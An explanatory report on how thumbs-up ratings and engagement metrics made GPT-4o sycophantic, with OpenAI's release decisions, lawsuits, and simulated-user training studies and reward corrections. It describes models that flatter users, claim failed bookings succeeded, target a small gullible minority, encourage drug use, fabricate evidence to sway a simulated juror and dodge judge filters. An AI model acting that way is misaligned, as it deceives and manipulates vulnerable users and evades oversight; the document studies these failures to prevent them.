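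In this example, how much flattery the thumbs reward causes depends on which other changes have already been made. Adding it first raises the share of flattering replies by 5 percentage points, while adding it last raises the share by 20. To measure the effect of thumbs ratings on GPT-4o, OpenAI would have to train versions with different combinations of the changes. It has published no such breakdown and called its explanation an early assessment, so the contribution of the thumbs data is unknown.

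Hill and Valentino-DeVries are more definite about the cause. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the update and traced the problem to too much weight on conversations that users had liked. That may well be right, but they don't explain how the teams ruled out the other changes.

If the thumbs reward was new in April, it can't explain why the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. That version, which employees called GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept GG anyway because it was better at maths, science and coding than earlier versions.

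It isn't clear how new the reward based on thumbs ratings was. In its first account, OpenAI described the ratings as a regular part of how it teaches its models, but in the second it wrote that the April update had "introduced" an additional reward based on them. Perhaps it had used the ratings in some other way before. Sycophancy could also have come from annotators' preferences or from earlier release tests.

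### The release decision

For the April update, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different training recipes. They picked the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried them on some users in A/B tests. According to four employees who spoke to the Times, users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

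The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH by hand in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the Times that HH felt off, that it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this impression. Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

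OpenAI and the employees give different accounts of how clearly the testers identified the problem. The company acknowledged that some testers had found the model slightly off, but wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before the launch and overrode it.

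No one disputes that OpenAI launched the update because the users who tried it had responded well. OpenAI later called this decision "the wrong call". This is the best-supported part of the case, since a company has little reason to falsely admit that it misread its users. It also doesn't depend on how HH became sycophantic. Even if the thumbs reward had contributed nothing, user feedback would still have helped get a sycophantic model released to hundreds of millions of people.

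It is less clear why people in the test liked a model that the public complained about. The complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users, so perhaps most people liked HH and kept quiet. Or flattery may work less well once people know that others are getting it too. Someone in an A/B test sees only the praise addressed to them, but after the release, people could see from other users' posts that ChatGPT was flattering everyone. The second explanation would fit the prediction that ratings can't reveal when replies are becoming alike across users. Ratings from the days after the release might distinguish the two explanations, but OpenAI hasn't published them.

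An average can also hide harm to a small group. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 100,000 users would include about 70 such users. Even if a new model were dangerous for all of them, their ratings would barely affect the result, and some of them might rate it very highly.

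OpenAI first responded by promising to give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That would help only if the company measured satisfaction by something other than return visits, because HH had also done better on daily returns. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI tracks whether users return because it shows that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, though, users can keep returning to a product that is barely useful to them.

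In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. They may have used it more because they were already lonely or unwell, but a company that looked only at usage would have counted their heavy use as a success.

### Whether to train on thumbs at all

Some people who had worked at OpenAI thought the company should draw a stronger conclusion. Ryan Lowe, a former researcher there, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all, because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. Emmett Shear, who was briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive in 2023, argued that the reward for reinforcement learning should never come from users. A model that exploits a reward for solving maths problems produces faulty answers, which is tolerable, but one that exploits a reward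 for pleasing users learns to manipulate people.

OpenAI defended the signal from user ratings as often useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". This is a reasonable defence of thumbs-down ratings, but critics were mainly worried about thumbs-up ratings. Thumbs-down ratings can also encourage sycophancy if users give them to replies that correct the user.

The critics' remedy would change training but not the release decision. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, wanted the company to have a test for every goal in its Model Spec. Such tests could be used in both training and the release decision. They would have covered sycophancy, but not problems that nobody had thought to put in the document.

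### New rules and a less agreeable model

OpenAI promised to change how it approves releases. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, can now block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and testers' judgments can count as evidence alongside measurements. The company also promised to include sycophancy tests in its launch process, to let volunteers try some models early and to publish the known limitations of each update. It didn't promise to stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

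OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was less sycophantic by the company's own measures. According to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training, because it believed a system prompt influences a model less than further training does.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-5, main model | GPT-5, reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy score on fixed test conversations | 0.145 | 0.052 | 0.040 |
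| Sycophantic replies in live use, free users | Baseline | −69% | – |
| Sycophantic replies in live use, paying users | Baseline | −75% | – |

The figures for live use came from early A/B tests and a random sample of replies, so OpenAI was now using its release tests to check for the problem they had missed in April. But if the grader behind these figures resembled the one used as a reward, some of the improvement may come from the model learning to avoid what that grader penalizes. Outside evidence also suggests improvement, though it concerns mental health more than flattery. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation.

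OpenAI also kept training on user feedback. GPT-5 included a router, a component that decides which of several models answers a message. The company trained it continuously on signals such as which replies users preferred and when they switched models, along with measured correctness. This seems safer than using feedback to reward the replies themselves, but a router could still learn to send people to whichever model flatters them most.

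### Pressure to bring the warmth back

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, and some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after some paying users asked for more time to adapt and said they preferred its warmth. It also made GPT-5 friendlier. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, quotes the announcement, in which OpenAI promised small touches such as "Good question" and "Great start". OpenAI reported that its internal tests had found no rise in sycophancy. The phrases show that feedback was again shaping the model's tone, this time through complaints and a deliberate company decision, though a model can plausibly open with "Good question" and still correct the user.

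Commercial pressure pushed in the same direction. According to four employees, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff in October 2025 that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users. A memo linked to his message set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. That same month, OpenAI released an update developed with the help of more than 170 mental health experts, and reported 65 to 80 percent fewer replies that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations. The company was evidently trying to make ChatGPT both safer and more popular. That may be possible, but user numbers measure only popularity.

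OpenAI (2026) announced in January that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, because only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of daily users, so that was probably hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also a poor measure of how many people had liked the model, because they had to select it in place of the default. OpenAI credited feedback from people who liked GPT-4o with shaping the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It also gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which let people who want a warm chatbot have one without making it warmer for everyone else.

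OpenAI may have had reasons besides low usage for removing the model. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI officials said in internal meetings that they found it difficult to contain GPT-4o's potential for harm. The model had been credited with large increases in ChatGPT's daily users. OpenAI continued to offer it to software developers after February, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

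### What the lawsuits add

Several lawsuits accuse OpenAI of designing GPT-4o to be sycophantic so that people would keep using it. One comes from the mother of Alice Carrier, who died by suicide in July 2025, about two months after the rollback. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that the April update made the model more sycophantic. As an example of the change, it quotes GPT-4o telling Alice that if her girlfriend's mother was angry, "that's on her". But the complaint dates this exchange to April 21, three days before the rollout began.

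In another case, Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o confirmed a man's belief that he was Jesus Christ, and quotes a message from March 28. The plaintiffs in these cases selected such messages from long chat histories. If they are accurate, they support Altman's remark that the trouble had started before the April update. OpenAI has contested such claims. The Decoder reports that in the case of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, the company argued that he had deliberately bypassed its safety filters.

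In October 2026, eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that the company was trying to manipulate users and increase engagement. OpenAI's own accounts support the narrower claim that it measured approval and usage, released the model that did best on those measures, and overrode its testers' doubts. A company can produce a sycophantic model this way without intending to.

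In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for records on how it keeps users engaged and for details about ChatGPT's sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. The legal process may bring out more evidence, possibly including the weight of the thumbs reward and the full results of the A/B tests on HH.

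## Training experiments with simulated users

Testing on the public whether thumbs ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic could mean knowingly giving some people a chatbot that encourages their bad ideas. Researchers outside AI companies also rarely have millions of users to experiment on, so some have used language models to simulate users. This harms no real users and lets the researchers control what the simulated users like, what they can see and how many are easily misled. The results apply to real products only if real users behave enough like the simulated ones.

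### A feedback loop in four settings

Williams and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write about 130,000 conversation openings. In each round, Llama replied to a sample of them, and a second language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.

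They then trained the model with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which uses single rated replies instead of pairs, to make replies like those with a thumbs-up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs-down less likely. The new model wrote the replies for the next round, and the loop continued until the ratings stopped rising.

| Setting | What earned high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
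| Therapy talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as gambling or taking drugs | To encourage the user, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed, which the user couldn't see | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | A user who had gone ahead with something risky and, in the simulation, enjoyed it | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
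| Politics | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

Before training, the model almost never behaved harmfully, except in some of the advice conversations. It learned to behave harmfully within a few rounds of training. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit wonders about selling medicine from her pharmacy and replacing it once she wins. The trained model calls this a loan and tells her how to avoid being noticed.

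Some of these behaviours carried over to settings the model hadn't trained on. For example, a model trained only on the advice conversations also lied about bookings. Google's Gemma-2 models, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned behaviour similar to Llama's.

### Finding the 2 percent

Most people who tell a chatbot about an addiction probably don't want it to encourage them. So in the therapy setting, Williams and colleagues also tested a mixed population, in which most users rated replies higher when they discouraged the harmful plan and a minority preferred encouragement. The model could read notes about each user, like those a chatbot with a memory feature might keep. The notes described the minority as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

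Even when the minority was only 2 percent of users, the model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else sensible advice. ChatGPT had roughly 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and 2 percent of them would be 10 million people.

The model can reply to the minority differently than to the other 98 percent of users, so the majority doesn't protect the minority. A smaller group provides fewer examples to learn from, but its members' preferences are just as strong.

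The researchers checked whether the word "gullible" had made susceptible users, who were half of the users in these tests, too easy to target. When the notes differed only in a hint about the user's favourite colour, red for susceptible users and blue for the rest, the model learned to target the red group even faster. It can therefore learn whom to target from any detail that correlates with the ratings, even one unrelated to gullibility.

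In another test, both groups of users opened their conversations identically, so the model had to distinguish them by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent with the others. A model that can't reliably tell users apart also gives some encouragement to people who never wanted it.

Williams and colleagues also had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, it reasoned that a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days should take some to keep his job. When the researchers changed only his character traits to those of a less susceptible user, it urged him not to. Written reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, but a reviewer who trusted these explanations would have been misled.

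### Safeguards and tests

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and each helped in some settings but not in others. They first mixed public safety datasets into the training data, which did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. They also used another language model to judge the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This filtering often worked better, but in the booking setting it led the model to steer users away from booking, for instance by raising doubts about their travel plans, instead of lying about the failed booking. This was harder for the judge to recognise than open encouragement of drug use.

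Standard tests often missed the change. The researchers used two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study of annotators' preferences. One checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the other checks whether it praises a poem more when the user says they like it. Many of the harmful models scored about the same as before training. When only 2 percent of users had been susceptible, the scores didn't change at all, which makes sense because nothing in the tests identifies a user as susceptible. Adding safety data improved some scores but didn't fix the behaviour in the therapy setting.

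Tests that look at a single reply can also miss sycophancy that appears later in a conversation. *FIGS* (2026), a sycophancy test built on longer simulated conversations, found that 94 percent of the failures its graders cited came after the first reply.

### Training for sales, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used simulated audiences to train Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign speeches and social media posts about news articles. They instructed the models to stay faithful to the source material. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, each picked the one they preferred. The researchers then trained the model on the majority's choice. In a variant called text feedback, the model also learned to predict the reasons the simulated people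 gave.

GPT-4o then checked the texts for problems. The table shows what share of texts had each problem before and after training with text feedback, and gives the relative change in brackets.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% to 1.27% (+40%) | 2.28% to 2.60% (+14%) |
| Populist language in speeches | 26.69% to 29.87% (+12%) | 23.02% to 24.97% (+8%) |
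| Disinformation in speeches | 5.70% to 7.23% (+27%) | 5.08% to 6.41% (+26%) |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.66% to 4.79% (+189%) | 7.78% to 5.53% (−29%) |
| Encouragement of unsafe acts in posts | 1.60% to 1.86% (+16%) | 0.98% to 1.37% (+40%) |

The most cited result is the 189 percent rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts. The rate rose from 1.66 to 4.79 percent, or from about 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024. After the same training, Qwen's posts won 57.5 percent of comparisons against the untrained model's posts, up from an even 50 percent. Llama's posts also became more popular, winning 52.4 percent of comparisons, but their disinformation rate fell, so posts could evidently gain popularity with this audience without more disinformation.

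"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. GPT-4o checked for any number or quantitative claim that wasn't in the source. In one of the paper's examples, a post gives the death toll of a bombing as 80 when the article's figure was at least 78. That is a real error in a news post, but most people would call it carelessness. The check would also miss a completely false story with no numbers.

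Most of the other changes are small. The 40 percent rise in misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches amounts to about four more pitches in 1,024. With samples this size, the rise in disinformation in Qwen's posts is the only increase in the table clearly larger than chance would produce. Nine of the ten rates rose, which is better evidence of a general tendency than any of the smaller increases.

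But this tendency depended on the audience. The simulated people in the table had short biographies, some taken from film characters such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. When El and Zou instead described the audience by age, sex, education, income and place of residence, populist language and misrepresentation still increased, but disinformation in speeches didn't change on average and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. With this audience and the simpler training method, only five of the ten rates rose.

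The paper's abstract also makes the trade-off look tidier than it was by pairing Llama's 4.9 percent gain in votes with Qwen's 22.3 percent increase in disinformation.

El and Zou also tested their results on real people, which is unusual in this kind of research. They showed 38 people pairs of Llama's sales pitches for 49 products, one written before training with text feedback and one after, and asked which would make them more likely to buy. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent, while the simulated audience had chosen it 55.9 percent of the time. The match is partly luck, because a sample this small could easily have been off by several points, but people seemed to like what the simulated audience liked.

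But this check provides little evidence about dishonesty, because GPT-4o found misrepresentation in only 2.6 percent of the trained model's pitches, which would be about one of the 49. People must have preferred the new pitches mostly for other reasons, so a company could probably have removed the misleading pitches and kept nearly all of the gain.

### Persuading a simulated juror

A separate experiment from October 2026 found a much larger increase in fabrication. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen models play the prosecutor in criminal cases heard at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A larger Qwen model played a juror and gave a probability that it would convict after each of three rounds. The reward was the total rise in that probability. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, which made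 invented claims easier to identify than in a sales pitch.

When the juror was stubborn, starting with a 10 percent chance of convicting, the number of fabricated claims per case rose from about one to more than six after 100 training steps. The 8-billion-parameter prosecutor then raised the juror's chance of convicting by 86 percentage points, compared with 37 before training.

The 4-billion-parameter prosecutor learned to fabricate something in about 73 percent of cases when the juror started out neutral, and in nearly all cases when the juror started out stubborn. Logical arguments were also associated with more persuasion, but the reward included no bonus for honesty.

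When Wei and colleagues asked the models whether their own fabricated claims were true, later versions were worse at recognising the false ones than earlier versions. Training the models to recognise fabrications made them almost perfect at it, but they still used misleading tactics about as often as before. Directly penalising those tactics cut their use by more than half, but the models also became less persuasive than those trained without the penalty. The same Qwen model played the juror, assigned the penalties and graded the results, so some of that reduction may come from learning to avoid the tactics this grader detects.

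Because this experiment rewarded persuasion rather than approval, the result is more relevant to chatbots that sell or negotiate than to those trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

### Whether simulated users resemble people

The main objection to Williams and colleagues' experiment is that the susceptible users rewarded harmful replies because the researchers had told them to. The instructions for rating a conversation about overspending said that the susceptible user wanted the chatbot to approve of the overspending. In the booking setting, the instructions said that the user didn't like errors, and the chatbot's instructions said that users couldn't see error messages. The experiment therefore shows what training can do if some people reward harmful replies, but it can't show that people do reward them.

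Williams and colleagues accept much of this. They call parts of the setup unrealistic, such as the booking tool that always fails, and say they wanted to show that harm can emerge in plausible situations, not to measure how often it would. Their main reply is that the average simulated user doesn't have to be realistic, because if a model can learn to find and exploit 2 percent of users, it is enough that a small minority gives this kind of feedback.

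Such a minority quite plausibly exists. In rated Claude conversations, users who had visibly adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs-up than average. Williams and colleagues also note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do serious harm happened on platforms known to train on user feedback. That evidence is weaker, because companion apps may attract more vulnerable users however they are trained.

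But the reply also depends on training being able to distinguish the minority's ratings from everyone else's. In the simulation, every model response got a rating, and susceptible users rewarded encouragement consistently. Real ratings are much sparser. If 2 percent of Meta AI's users were susceptible and left hearts as often as everyone else, they would account for about 2,000 of the 100,000 hearts in Meta's training data, spread over everything they talked about. Meta's reward model might well have failed to learn from those 2,000 hearts that this group wants different responses, since it learned to recognise cheerfulness much better than factual accuracy. A larger reward model that could read users' histories would have a better chance.

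Simulated users also don't experience the consequences, whereas a real traveller eventually finds out that there is no ticket and may come back to complain. Most of the simulated conversations lasted only one or two turns, and when the researchers tried up to ten, training became too unstable to learn much from.

Studies that compare simulated users with real ones have found large differences. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people and 31 language models played customers with the same airline and shopping problems. The simulated customers were more cooperative and complained less. GPT-4o was polite in 49 percent of its messages, compared with 15 percent for people. A customer service agent solved 64 percent of the problems for people and up to 78 percent for the most capable simulated customers. GPT-5.1 rated the same conversations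 as the human participants, and its ratings were higher for willingness to use the agent again and much higher for how human-like the agent was.

Errors in such ratings could make a simulation's results either too alarming or too reassuring. If simulated users forgive a chatbot too easily, it can go unpenalised for behaviour that would annoy real people. A simulated user who is always polite may never reward a chatbot for joining in a furious rant, though a real user might.

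Training with unrealistic simulated users can also fail to improve an assistant for real ones. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained small assistants in conversations with different simulated users, then had 283 people compare them. An assistant trained with an ordinary language model playing the user scored better with that simulated user, but people preferred it to the original only 51 percent of the time. When the simulated user had first learned from real people's messages in WildChat, the figure was 58 percent. In both cases, language models judged the whole conversation to set the reward, so the experiment tests the realism of what simulated users say, not of how they rate.

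The sales pitches probably worked on real people because choosing between two short texts is much easier to simulate than a conversation, where small errors in a simulated user's responses can build up over several turns. Suh and colleagues found the largest differences in creative writing and role-play, and no significant difference in maths or coding.

*FIGS* found similar rates of sycophancy with three different simulated users, but language models can share the same unrealistic habits, so this agreement doesn't settle whether real users would produce similar rates. According to *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026), earlier studies found that simulated users hide differences between demographic groups. That is a serious problem for research on targeting, which depends on how a small group differs from everyone else.

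Some evidence from real raters is consistent with the simulations. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead annotators about factual and coding questions. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit than annotators, because a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge its reply. The Wen study supports the results on deception better than those on therapy talk, where the simulated users knew what the model was encouraging them to do and wanted it.

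A better test of targeting would fit simulated raters to real ratings, much as Suh and colleagues fitted simulated users to real messages. This test would need ratings linked to individual users over time, which companies rarely share.

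## Correcting how the rating signal is used

A company can keep collecting the same ratings but change how it uses them. It can balance them with other rewards, limit how strongly training optimizes for them, correct them for known biases, or give other tests priority over them when deciding whether to launch.

### Adding a reward for accuracy

In the running example, agreeing replies score 0.2 higher than correcting ones, and training with β = 0.1 raises their share from 20 to 65 percent. If the developer adds a reward of 0.3 for accurate replies, agreeing replies score 0.1 lower than correcting ones. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e⁻¹, or 0.37, and the share of agreeing replies falls from 20 to about 8 percent.

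This assumes that the accuracy score detects every false reply. Any false reply it misses also receives the accuracy reward and keeps its lead of 0.2.

| False replies that the accuracy score catches | Replies that agree after training | Share of those that the score misses |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8% | 0% |
| 90% | 21% | 69% |
| Half | 49% | 95% |
| None | 65% | 100% |

If the score catches 90 percent of false replies, the rate of agreement ends up about where it started. The developer might not notice, because the false replies it can detect fall from 18 percent to under 7 percent. A score based on human judgments is likely to miss some errors in this way, since annotators notice fewer errors in assertive writing. An accuracy reward is most dependable when running the code or opening the source can show whether a reply is correct. Users' own ratings are also least misleading in those cases.

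### Penalising agreement

A developer can also subtract a penalty from every reply that agrees with a false claim. Shapira and colleagues derived the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common than before:

penalty = β × log(mean of e^(r/β) for agreeing replies ÷ mean of e^(r/β) for correcting replies)

If the result is negative, the reward already favours correction and no penalty is needed. Among models that meet the condition, this one is closest in KL divergence to the model the uncorrected reward would have produced, so it should keep most of the other things learned from the ratings.

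In the running example, the penalty equals the gap of 0.2. But the exponentials give most of the weight to the highest scores. Suppose correcting replies and nine in ten agreeing replies score 0, while the remaining agreeing replies also flatter the user and score 0.5. The average gap is 0.05, but the penalty needed to hold agreement at 20 percent of replies is about 0.28. Because this penalty treats agreement as a yes-or-no matter, it doesn't stop agreement from becoming more extreme. The flattering kind grows from a tenth of the agreeing replies to 94 percent of them.

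The developer also has to know that the user is wrong, or the penalty will discourage agreement with users who are right. Agreement is itself hard to detect, because users often imply their view and a neutral reply can look like a soft endorsement. Shapira and colleagues warn that training may exploit the detector's mistakes. They did not test their penalty, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling.

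Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, trained models with an agreement penalty and four other rewards. For each of 800 questions, they prepared two opposing sets of evidence. The model saw one set and a user's opinion, stated with a low, medium or high claim to authority. A small language model that recognises contradictions then compared the reply with an answer given to the same evidence without the pressure. The training rewarded replies for staying close to that answer and penalised them for hedging or endorsing the user's opinion. This method works even for questions without a known right answer, but it does little to correct mistakes that a model makes without pressure.

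The team then used a test from the 2023 study of annotators' preferences, in which a user suggests a wrong answer to a quiz question. Five models showed sycophancy in 69 to 80 percent of cases before training and 53 to 64 percent afterwards. Each model improved by about 16 points, although the training had not included this kind of pressure.

On another benchmark, two kinds of sycophancy, emotional validation and indirectness, fell by 11 to 18 points. There was no improvement in accepting the user's framing or in uncritical moral endorsement, the failures that matter most when someone asks for advice about a quarrel. The training included no reward for user approval, so the results don't show whether the penalty would still work alongside one.

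The rewards seemed to correct separate faults. When Mohsin and colleagues removed the agreement penalty, their measure of agreement and hedging rose from 0 to 0.29 and the other measures barely changed. When they instead removed the reward for resisting pressure, answers drifted about five times as much under pressure. However, the same contradiction detector was used for both the rewards and these measures, so the quiz results are better evidence.

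### Thresholds in place of weights

A weighted sum lets high approval offset low helpfulness. The alternative is to count approval only for replies that pass a quality threshold. The table compares the two methods on three invented replies, using weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for predicted hearts in the weighted sum.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Hearts | Weighted sum | Hearts count only if helpfulness is at least 0.8 |
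|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, complete answer | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Warm, slightly vaguer answer | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Cheerful goodbye | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.35 |

The weighted sum ranks the goodbye above the plain answer, while the threshold ranks it below. Han and colleagues propose a similar threshold rule for the farewells that their heart reward produced. They expect a helpfulness model to accept "bye" when the user is leaving and score it lower otherwise, but they left testing this to future work. The rule would also add a helpfulness check for replies to the heart prompts, which they graded only on hearts during training.

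The threshold doesn't help a plain answer compete with a warmer, vaguer one, because approval counts in full once a reply passes. Training therefore tends to produce replies that are only just helpful enough to pass. If the helpfulness score itself favours agreement, sycophantic replies will pass.

Setting a minimum for average helpfulness amounts to using a weighted sum whose weights adjust until the average is high enough. Shapira and colleagues obtained their penalty in a similar way, from a limit on average agreement. Unlike with a threshold for each reply, a model could meet this minimum and still say goodbye too early in some chats, as long as its other replies were helpful enough to compensate.

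### Filtering and caps

Using ratings only to filter training data limits the damage a rare error can do. In the earlier business plan example, direct training raised the share of replies that promised to make the user a billionaire from 0.1 to 96 percent. If the proxy only picks the best of four replies, no reply can become more than four times as likely in one round, so the share rises to 0.4 percent.

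Repeating the process undoes much of this protection. If each new model learns only from the winners, the share grows to 1.6, 6, 23 and then 64 percent over the next four rounds. But the company can inspect the model between rounds, which is probably the main benefit of Nie and colleagues' decision to use predicted thumbs-ups for filtering rather than as a direct reward.

Their other safeguard, a cap on how often the reward model ranks a new version above the old one, also limits the change in each update but not the total change over many updates. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, their ideal rate of 60 percent corresponds to a reward score 0.41 points higher. If eight versions in a row each gained that much on the same reward model, it would rank the last above the original 96 percent of the time.

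The cap therefore works only if the company keeps collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model. At Meta, a reward model trained on data up to September 2024 matched annotators' choices on 73 percent of pairs from its latest batch, but on only 56 to 58 percent of pairs from the next three batches. Adding each new batch to the training data brought accuracy on that batch back up, but retraining can't correct flaws in the preferences themselves.

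A second reward model is a weak check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Nie and colleagues found that predictions of thumbs-ups and continued chats correlated highly with their main preference model's scores. These predictions also trended upwards from version 7 to version 12, which failed its A/B test.

### Removing length and style

Developers can discard comparisons in which the two replies differ too much in length, or estimate the effect of length and subtract it, as style control does for arena votes. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, edited finished reward models instead. They fed a model a concise and a verbose version of the same correct maths answers and took the average difference between its internal activations. This gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that tracks verbosity. Before the model computes a score, the edit removes that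 direction from its representation h of the reply:

h_new = h − (p · h)p

The team tested five public reward models. In the oldest, the edit reduced the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Several newer models, which had been trained not to favour long replies, penalised verbosity so heavily that they chose some short wrong answers over long correct ones. The edit reduced this bias as well.

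The effects on accuracy were small. When the edited models picked the best of 64 answers to maths problems, they were right 62.8 percent of the time, up from 62.1 percent. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark for reward models fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. The edit seems worth making if a company wants shorter replies, but it doesn't make a reward model much better at identifying good replies.

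Confidence was harder to correct safely. All five reward models scored a blunt wrong answer higher than the same answer with "I'm not entirely sure" added. An edit against this preference helped, but results varied when the models had to choose between labels of low, medium and high confidence. At full strength, an edit raised the correlation between the chosen label and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one model and cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another. A developer would need to tune the correction for each reward model.

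The method worked less well on agreement than on verbosity. Fein and colleagues found that when a user suggested a wrong answer, reward models favoured it in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even though they got the same questions right without the suggestion. Weakening this tendency also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. The difference makes sense because verbosity is visible in the text, whereas agreement is a fault only if the user is mistaken.

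Users often leave hearts at the end of a chat, so a reply's position in the conversation can affect its rating. To correct for this, it is safer to adjust for what the user wrote before the reply, such as "thanks, that's all", than to compare final replies only with each other. A premature goodbye can itself end the chat, and comparing only final replies would hide that harm.

### Adjusting for who rates

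*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) assumes that users give positive feedback only when they like a reply and also choose to respond to it, so silence doesn't count as dislike. *CausalRM* estimates each user's chance of giving feedback on a reply and uses it to reweight the training examples. In the earlier example, users rated 1.5 percent of agreeing replies and 1 percent of correcting ones. Dividing the thumbs-up rates of 0.9 and 0.6 percent by those rating rates gives 60 percent approval for both, which removes the agreeing replies' false advantage.

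The company has to estimate each user's chance of leaving a rating without knowing what the users who left none thought. If people click mainly when they are delighted, that chance depends on the opinion the company is trying to measure. The corrected data can also be noisy. A rating from someone with a 1 in 10,000 chance of clicking counts ten times as much as one from someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance, so a few odd clicks can have a large effect.

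Users also choose the prompts whose replies they rate. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask more specialised questions and prefer more technical answers. A reward model trained on their ratings might score jargon highly for everyone who asks about a rare disease. To correct for this, a developer needs a record of whatever influences both the prompts and the ratings. The data also needs overlap, meaning that each kind of user has some chance of rating each kind of exchange.

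The researchers simulated two groups of raters, one that cared about helpfulness and one that cared about harmlessness, and tested what happens when the groups rate no prompts in common. When each group had rated only its own kind of prompt, three reward models correctly predicted its preferences on the other kind less than 55 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Mixing the prompts helped all three, and so did a design that discouraged the model from encoding which group a prompt came from. But the researchers gave the models each rater's priorities, which a chatbot company would have to guess.

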